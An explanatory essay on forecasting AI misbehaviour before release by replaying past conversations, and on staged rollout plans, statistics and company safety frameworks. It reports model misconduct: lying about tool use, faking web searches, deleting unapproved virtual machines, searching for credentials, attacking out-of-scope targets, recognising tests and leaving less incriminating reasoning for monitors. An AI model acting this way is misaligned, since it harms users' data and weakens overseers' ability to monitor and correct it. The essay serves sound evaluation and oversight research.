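A bigger trial puts more people at risk, but a company can also gather evidence by replaying past conversations. Suppose the company behind the email agent has offered a simpler drafting assistant for a year. In one old conversation, Omar asked it to tell Anna Schmidt that her tax return was ready. The company can give the new agent that conversation up to and including Omar's request, and see which of his two Anna Schmidts it writes to, without sending the email.

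In a deployment simulation, the company could replay one opening from each of 300,000 people, most of whom would never join a preview. If none of the replies included a misdirected draft, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such drafts at 1 in 100,000, compared with about 1 in 6,700 for the 20,000 volunteer sessions. But this limit assumes the agent behaves in a replay as it would in real use.

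### The five steps of a replay

Researchers at OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
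2. They have the new model write the next reply.
3. They run an automated audit that searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody was tracking.
4. They have another model, the grader, check each reply against a fixed description of every kind of misbehaviour they track. The share it flags is their forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

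The fifth step makes it possible to check the forecast. If a company forecasts 20 violations per 100,000 replies, it can later compare that figure with the rate in actual use, and the size of the error helps it judge how far to trust the next forecast. A score of 95% safe answers on a set of difficult prompts can't be checked this way, because ordinary users don't send that mix of prompts.

The replay stops after one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

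### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content, help with violent crime and lying about tool use. They made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The first two were already in use, so their forecasts were retrospective.

They first tested whether a replay could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. When the real rate changed by at least 1.5×, the replay got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

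Those percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for the replay and 7 of the same 13 for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts provoked no violations from either the old or the new model and so gave no prediction. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Counting smaller changes as well, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The replay was still better, but a few cases from three closely related models aren't enough to tell by how much.

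Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table gives five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast from replay | Real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it has indicated are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
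| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast from replayed conversations was that this would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

Across all 20 behaviours, the replay was no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance, and the test gave p = 0.66. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about two times in three. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% figure but not this result.

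Williams and colleagues defend the replay by pointing out that it beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved by at least 1.5×. That comparison favours the replay, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on behaviours selected for having changed, and a developer can't make that selection before release. But the replay can warn of a change, which a no-change forecast never can. It showed that lying about tools would triple, and OpenAI could have acted on that.

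The team registered its first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. It then improved its software and registered a second set in April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real results but too late to inform the decision to release. After seeing the results, the team corrected errors in the comparison figures. The replay's rates then beat estimates from the difficult prompts with p = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation because the corrections came late. With the forecasts OpenAI had before the release, p was 0.13.

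To find out where the errors came from, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect replay would reproduce the real rates, so any gap must come from the replay software or chance, not from a change in what users ask. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the gap arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT uses, a problem they say they have since fixed.

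Only new forecasts can show whether the fix worked. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used it to replay GPT-5.4 conversations. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company then changed its software so much that it couldn't fairly compare the resulting forecasts with the real rates. The method needs that comparison to be worth trusting, and OpenAI promised to make such comparisons a priority.

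For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed the same conversations with both the old and new models and compared the results, so a software fault that affects both models equally cancels out. From this, OpenAI expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad mental health responses to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. However, it treated a change as significant at the 10% level without adjusting for the number of behaviours it tested. For every 20 behaviours that hadn't changed, it could expect up to two false alarms.

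The audit for unknown faults has had one success so far. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. However, they already knew what to look for when they ran this test, and the behaviour was fairly common. After GPT-5.4's release, the audit found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. This rules out new faults above roughly 3 per 100,000 conversations, but only if the audit detects everything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

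### Whose conversations OpenAI used

A replay includes people who would never join a waitlist, but OpenAI's sample still didn't represent all users. Williams and colleagues excluded employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, Codex users and businesses that use the models through the API. They also excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

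Some of these people probably use ChatGPT differently. Someone with an embarrassing medical question has good reason to open a Temporary Chat, and an accountant who uploads tax returns has good reason to withhold her data. Omar's attachments, his privacy settings and his firm's Enterprise account could each exclude him from the sample.

Comparing forecasts with real rates can't reveal this problem, because OpenAI measured the real rates in conversations that had passed through the same filters. The forecasts could match those rates perfectly and still be wrong for Enterprise customers. Reweighting can't fix it either, because the sample contains no Enterprise conversations.

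A company that wants to include these people needs their permission, and for email it also has to consider the people who wrote to them. OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information before the study and published only totals. Removing this information is harder with email, where the agent may need the names to choose the right recipient. The company could replace each name with an invented one, as long as it gives both Anna Schmidts the same invented name, since the shared name makes the task difficult.

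The date of the conversations matters too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions, but the finding suggests replaying the most recent conversations available. The team had used conversations from a longer period because they expected these to cover more situations.

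### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replays may also make a model less likely to detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a good result predicts little about its behaviour with customers.

For OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It seemed to identify most of the traditional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

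A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. The team therefore also searched the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, it wrote that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

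These figures show that replays look much more natural than exam questions or invented scenarios. They provide less evidence on whether replays improve on OpenAI's own difficult prompts, many of which also come from real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that those prompts don't have the same problem.

### Replaying employees' coding sessions

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat because the agent needs the results of its actions. If the email agent searches the inbox, something has to return search results. Running an unreleased agent on the real inbox would defeat the purpose, since it could leak or delete mail during the test.

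To avoid this, Williams and colleagues had another model invent the results. They started with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. They then replayed sessions with GPT-5.5. When it tried to run a command or contact a service, the simulator answered in place of the real tool. The simulator had four aids:

- the rest of the original session, so it could return the same result for the same action
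- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool requests and their results
- access to some live services that let it read but change nothing

To measure realism, the team showed a judge model two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, about the rate expected from guessing.

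That result was close to a best case, because the team had tuned the simulator over eight rounds and used only sessions whose full code it could recover. In later replays with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, simulated endings won 42% and 42.6% of comparisons. Sol was now the judge, so either the simulations had become less convincing or the new judge was better at detecting them.

One forecast matched what happened afterwards, which is a better sign. When OpenAI replayed staff coding sessions, it found that Sol more often than GPT-5.5 took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring showed an increase of similar size when staff used Sol for real work, though OpenAI gives no figures for the comparison. In one case, an employee had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so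 it ran the clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed 54,218 staff coding tasks with Astra and Sol. The company's monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's, but flags for searching for login credentials were more common with Astra.

The overall improvement may partly reflect Astra's awareness of being tested. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The Decoder's statement that a model in a replay doesn't realise it is being tested is therefore too strong for Astra. The original sessions came from several models, so Astra may be more likely to suspect a test in general. Its rate was still well below the 41.1% or more that the evaluation company Apollo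 Research found in its tests of Astra. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

The other reason is that OpenAI's monitor relies on the chain of thought to judge what a model intended, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Astra could therefore have fewer flags partly because the monitor no longer detects some of its misbehaviour. The monitor would probably still catch a model deleting a server, but it could more easily miss a false claim to have checked a calculation.

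Even an accurate replay of staff sessions may not show how the model behaves with customers. In both system cards, OpenAI presents these results as evidence about risk inside the company and warns against reading them as a direct measure of safety outside it. Its employees often run models at the highest reasoning effort, which OpenAI suspects makes Sol persist when it should stop. They also work with the company's own code and credentials, so the same mistake may do more damage than it would on a customer's laptop. But a novice might not notice that the agent is about to delete the wrong machine. Customers could therefore see problems more or less often than employees do, and data from more employee sessions wouldn't show which.

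### Public conversations from volunteers

Outside researchers don't seem to have replicated the main study, and they couldn't fully do so without OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, by people who got free access in return for agreeing to share their chats. It is also a useful test of volunteer data, because OpenAI can compare forecasts based on these volunteers with the rates it later measured in ordinary use.

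Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

Old conversations from volunteers were better than nothing, and their errors were not enormous. But the gap between 2.44 and 1.75 doesn't measure the effect of volunteering alone, because the WildChat conversations are also two to three years older and began with weaker models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post from OpenAI, reports that about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

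The volunteer data was much worse for agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such behaviours as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include those six. The 37 may come from a different kind of average that gives more weight to a few very large errors. A second measure also showed significantly larger errors for the six, so the weakness seems real, though its size is unclear.

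Old public chats might help the company estimate how often the email agent writes something rude, but not how often it falsely claims to have sent an email, because few of the WildChat volunteers were asking for anything like sending an email.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding it mattered more for some behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a grader can't easily tell from a confident answer that the model had doubts.

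Public conversations may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat openings with 15 models from four companies and used an OpenAI model to check the responses for any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. Petri tests for much more serious misbehaviour, so both rankings may reflect general model quality. The judge could also favour OpenAI's models, although switching to a different OpenAI judge hardly changed the order.

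### What replays miss

Past conversations contain few requests for things that the old product couldn't do. Nobody asked the drafting assistant to answer 300 emails and send them, so a replay would hardly test the new agent's most dangerous ability. The company could write such requests itself or collect them from the staff trial, but it would have to guess how often customers will make them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

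A replay also can't show how people respond to the new model, because everything before the replayed reply comes from a conversation with the old one. If the new model writes better drafts, Omar may stop checking them, and if it is more sympathetic, Lena may start telling it about her divorce. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence three times as often as estimated from the replay. Changes in how people talked to it might explain some of that, though faults in the replay software could explain it too.

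OpenAI has separate tests for long conversations about mental health, in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies. These tests can reveal harm that builds up over many messages, but the simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to conversations with ordinary customers.

Replays are also likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. At 10 million sessions a day, the email agent would fail that way about once a day. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the openings most likely to cause trouble and adjusting the estimate for the oversampling, but this requires some idea of which openings those are.

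Tests designed to provoke a particular failure can find it much faster than replayed conversations can. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident, a situation that a replay of ordinary office work would almost never include. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

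## Deciding when to widen, hold or withdraw access

After each stage, the company can use evidence from staff trials, previews and replays to decide whether to widen access to the email agent, hold it at the current group while engineers look into a problem, or withdraw it. It should write down what would lead to each choice before the stage begins, because nobody knows at that point which criteria would delay the launch.

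### A plan for the email agent

The plan below is an illustration with invented figures. A task is one email that the agent drafts or sends, and a leak is private information reaching the wrong person. At every stage, the agent needs the user's approval before it can send anything.

| Stage | Permissions | Question | Tasks needed | Minimum time | Leak rate ruled out if there are no leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
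| 50 staff without access to live systems | Draft, send after approval | Does the off switch work, and is anything plainly wrong? | 10,000 | 2 weeks | Above 1 in 160 |
| All 500 staff | The same | Do other jobs bring out new faults? | 100,000 | 4 weeks | Above 1 in 1,600 |
| 1,000 volunteers | Draft only | What goes wrong in strangers' inboxes? | 20,000 | 4 weeks | Above 1 in 2,300 |
| Random 1% of eligible users | Draft only, then send after approval | Was the forecast for the public right? | 87,000 for each permission | 4 weeks for each permission | Above 1 in 10,000 |
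| Random 10% | Draft, send after approval | Do rarer faults appear, and can support staff cope? | 870,000 | 4 weeks | Above 1 in 100,000 |
| Everyone | The same | Do problems build up over time? | No fixed number | Monitoring continues | |

The last column uses the rule of three. Ruling out a leak rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent tasks without a leak (3 ÷ 0.0001). If each outside user contributes 20 tasks, the design effect from the earlier example raises this to 87,000, and admitting whole organisations may raise it further. The staff figures assume 200 tasks per person, which is why 100,000 staff tasks provide weaker evidence than 20,000 volunteer tasks.

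The minimum times matter even when tasks arrive quickly. With the feature in 1% of the 10 million daily sessions it expects, the company could collect 87,000 tasks within a day, but nearly all would come from people trying out a new button. The 20 tasks it counts for each person should therefore come from across the whole four weeks.

The rollout stops at any stage if there is a leak, if an agent acts outside its permissions or works around a control, or if the off switch fails. Less serious problems only hold it at its current stage.

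| Stage | Hold if | Who decides to widen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 staff | An agent is still acting a minute after engineers turn it off | Product lead |
| All staff | More than 1 draft in 200 is addressed to the wrong person | Product lead and head of security |
| Volunteers | Test attacks succeed more often than the notice says, or engineers can't explain a reported fault | Product lead and head of security |
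| Random 1% | Misaddressed drafts exceed the forecast at any of five planned checks | A review group with no stake in the launch date |
| Random 10% | The same, or fault reports wait more than two days for an answer | The review group |
| Everyone | The fault rate rises above the rate in the 10% stage | The review group, every three months |

Any engineer on duty should be able to stop the rollout alone, but widening it requires approval from the people in the last column. An unnecessary stop delays the rollout by a few days, while widening it by mistake can expose a million people to a fault. After a stop, engineers cancel the running tasks, find the cause and show that the fix works before restarting the count at zero.

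Restarting the count without proof that the fix worked makes the test far too easy to pass. An agent that leaks once in 10,000 tasks on average has about a 5% chance of passing a single run of 30,000. If the company makes a useless fix after every failed run and allows up to ten runs, the agent's chance of passing rises to about 40%.

The test would also fail an agent that leaks only once in 100,000 tasks, a tenth of the allowed rate, about a quarter of the time. The company could instead require about 47,000 independent tasks and allow one minor leak, but it has to choose this version before the first leak.

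### The random 1%

The random 1% is the first group whose users resemble the public. Employees know the product and volunteers asked for it, but a random group includes people who skim the notice and have years of old email in their inboxes. In the earlier example of replies sent to a whole thread, the public's failure rate was more than four times the trial's. With a release to 1% of users, the company would see that gap on the first day, after 640 embarrassing emails instead of 64,000.

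This is why the plan at first lets the 1% draft but not send. The company's earlier evidence about sending came from staff, who may read drafts more carefully than ordinary users before approving them. Sending without approval is even riskier, so the company should treat it as a new feature and start again with 50 staff, after seeing how the 1% handle approval.

The trial group resembles the public only if the company draws it from everyone who will eventually have the agent. The current rule admits 1% of organisations on the top paid tier, so the company has to drop the paid-tier requirement. People in the trial choose whether to turn the agent on, as they will after the general release. The notice should be much the same in both periods, because a more frightening version during the trial would put off some of the users the company needs to observe.

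A random group also allows a fair comparison with the other 99%. The company needs to know how often people send emails to the wrong address without an agent.

The company should skip the random 1% stage if a single failure would do too much harm. Suppose a later version can pay invoices without approval, and one wrong transfer could leave a small firm unable to pay its staff. A random 1% of users would include careless people and some fraudsters. Releasing the feature to everyone would make such a failure about a hundred times as likely and no less harmful. If the company skips the random stage, it should therefore also withhold this permission from the public, though it might give access to a few vetted firms. Alternatively, it could reduce the harm, for example by limiting payments to $50, and then run the random stage.

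### Checking the results more than once

A company that checks a rollout every day will sometimes see a problem that isn't there. Suppose the agent misaddresses drafts exactly as often as forecast. A standard statistical test at the 5% level will wrongly show a difference one time in 20. If the company runs the test five times at equal intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% chance with five separate sets of data because each test includes the data from the previous ones, so the results tend to be similar.

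Sequential limits correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. With five checks, the company can use a significance level of about 1.6% each time to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Another common method starts with a level of about 0.0005% and relaxes it to about 4.1% at the last check. This keeps the final test at nearly full strength, but it will miss all but the largest faults in the first week. A constant level is usually better for a safety rollout, because a fault found early reaches fewer people.

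Widening access according to such tests is an approach that comes from LinkedIn. In *SQR* (2018), named for speed, quality and risk, its researchers wrote that as far as they knew, they were the first to study how to balance the three in online experiments. Widening access slowly delays a good feature, while doing so quickly can harm more users or leave too little time to measure the effect. The researchers warned that repeated daily testing inflates errors, and developed an algorithm that recommends the next step based on how much risk the company will tolerate. LinkedIn also built software to carry out the steps automatically.

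*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system that runs a sequential test every hour and reverts the rollout if an important measure has become significantly worse. Otherwise, it moves to the next stage the following day, through stages such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. In trials using data from a harmless feature, four versions of the system took an average of 52 to 67 hours to reach everyone, with samples averaging about 12,400 to 13,400. Checking that often at an uncorrected 5% level would give a false alarm about a third of the time.

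Such a system suits faults that show up quickly in ordinary measurements. Even if each item in a sample of 13,000 were an independent email task, finding no leaks would rule out only leak rates above about 1 in 4,300. Three days is also too short to see whether people stop reading their drafts. An automatic system can safely withdraw the email agent, but people should decide when to widen access to it.

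A later method starts from the total loss a company can accept. In *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), the company sets a loss budget and a tolerance δ, the highest acceptable chance of exceeding that budget. It then gives each stage t a smaller tolerance Δₜ, so that:

1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δₜ) ≤ δ

With five stages and a total tolerance of 5%, each stage can have a tolerance of about 1.02%. The algorithm limits the size of each stage accordingly and admits no one new once it is certain that the budget is used up.

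Suppose the company's budget allows it to waste $100,000 worth of its customers' time, and it fears a fault that would waste $5 worth in one session out of 100. If 1% of users had the agent, the fault would cost $5,000 a day and use up the budget in 20 days. It would take two days if 10% had the agent, and less than five hours if everyone did. So the company has to detect problems much faster at each stage than at the one before.

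Severe incidents need a different rule, under which a single incident should be enough to stop the rollout. Suppose the company expects one leak in 10,000 tasks, and the first happens within 1,000. Even if the forecast is right, there is about a 10% chance of a leak that early, so a test at the 5% level would not flag it and the rollout would continue. But the test only compares rates, so the engineers still wouldn't know whether the fault that sent one user's tax files to a stranger is about to do the same with another's. The agent should be off until they know.

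### What codes and company frameworks require

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to consider phasing in access, starting with registered users of the programming interface and opening it further after successful monitoring. A developer could consider this and decide against it. The code is also voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission adds that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so it probably isn't relevant to a company that builds an email agent on someone else's model.

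The largest developers also have their own frameworks. The table separates firm conditions from matters of judgement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the process that Google DeepMind (2025) announced for version 2 of its framework. All three are company policies, so a "firm" condition is one the company has said it intends to meet.

| Developer | Firm condition | Left to judgement |
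| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A model with "High" capability in a tracked area needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk before release | What counts as sufficient, and whether to widen access in steps |
| Anthropic | Protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons stay at least as strong, including access controls for trusted users exempt from filters | Whether a model's benefits justify its risks |
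| Google DeepMind | A governance body must approve a safety case, an argument that severe risks are acceptably low, before general availability | What risk is acceptable |

These conditions concern disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so Omar's leaked tax files would not count. Its framework lists widening access in steps only as an example of a possible safeguard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce this and to stay more protective than the competitor.

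One of the firmest rules in OpenAI's framework was that if a model reached the highest level, "Critical", the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level for cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for its release. It had already begun rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also writes the standard that the rule requires.

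OpenAI has since described a process closer to the email agent's plan. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff to outsiders. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so the process can delay a launch. But the process treats all outside use as one stage, so OpenAI has discretion over how to widen access from a few customers to everyone.

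OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Under it, OpenAI won't deploy a covered model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The company also records why it accepted the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Those conditions could work much like the email agent's stopping conditions if OpenAI acts on them.

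Anthropic's policy has become less strict about pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the policy's first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It publishes safety goals and grades its progress toward them, but calls the goals "not hard commitments".

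Google DeepMind's condition applies to general availability, so it seems to allow a limited preview before the governance body gives approval. In September 2025 the company extended its reviews to large internal rollouts of models above certain capability levels (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It has since published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

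### Whether gradual release is fair to early users

The main objection to gradual release is that it exposes people to harms the developer hasn't yet mitigated. The 1,000 volunteers find the faults, and everyone else gets the repaired version. Whether this is a good objection depends on what the company would otherwise do. A gradual release exposes fewer people to each fault than giving the agent to everyone on the first day, but more than testing until the faults are fixed.

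Defenders reply that some failures appear only in use, so the company could test for years without finding them. OpenAI partly supports both sides. It treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do in real use, which implies that tests will miss things. But it also recognises that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards before any harm has occurred. These positions are compatible if developers put safeguards against irreparable harms in place first, then learn about repairable faults from use.

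The cases so far support both sides. Staff using OpenAI's long-running model found failures that the company's tests had missed, which supports the defenders. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users supports the critics, because OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery and could have tested for it before anyone used the update.

Defenders would need to show which faults first appeared at each stage, that serious testing beforehand had missed them, and that the company fixed them before admitting more people. They would also have to count the harm to early users and to people who only received the agent's emails. Critics would need to show that testers could have found the same faults without exposing anyone to them, or that the harm outweighed what the company learned.

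It is hard to judge afterwards whether testers would have caught a fault before release, since almost any fault looks easy to test for once somebody has described it. A developer could get better evidence by keeping the version it gave to volunteers and giving it to new testers who haven't heard what went wrong. Suppose the volunteers found ten faults in four weeks. If the testers find eight of them in the same time, the company should have hired testers first. If they find only two, critics of the release would have to argue that the other eight did too much harm. That would be difficult if those faults were wrong greetings, and much easier if one was a leaked tax return.
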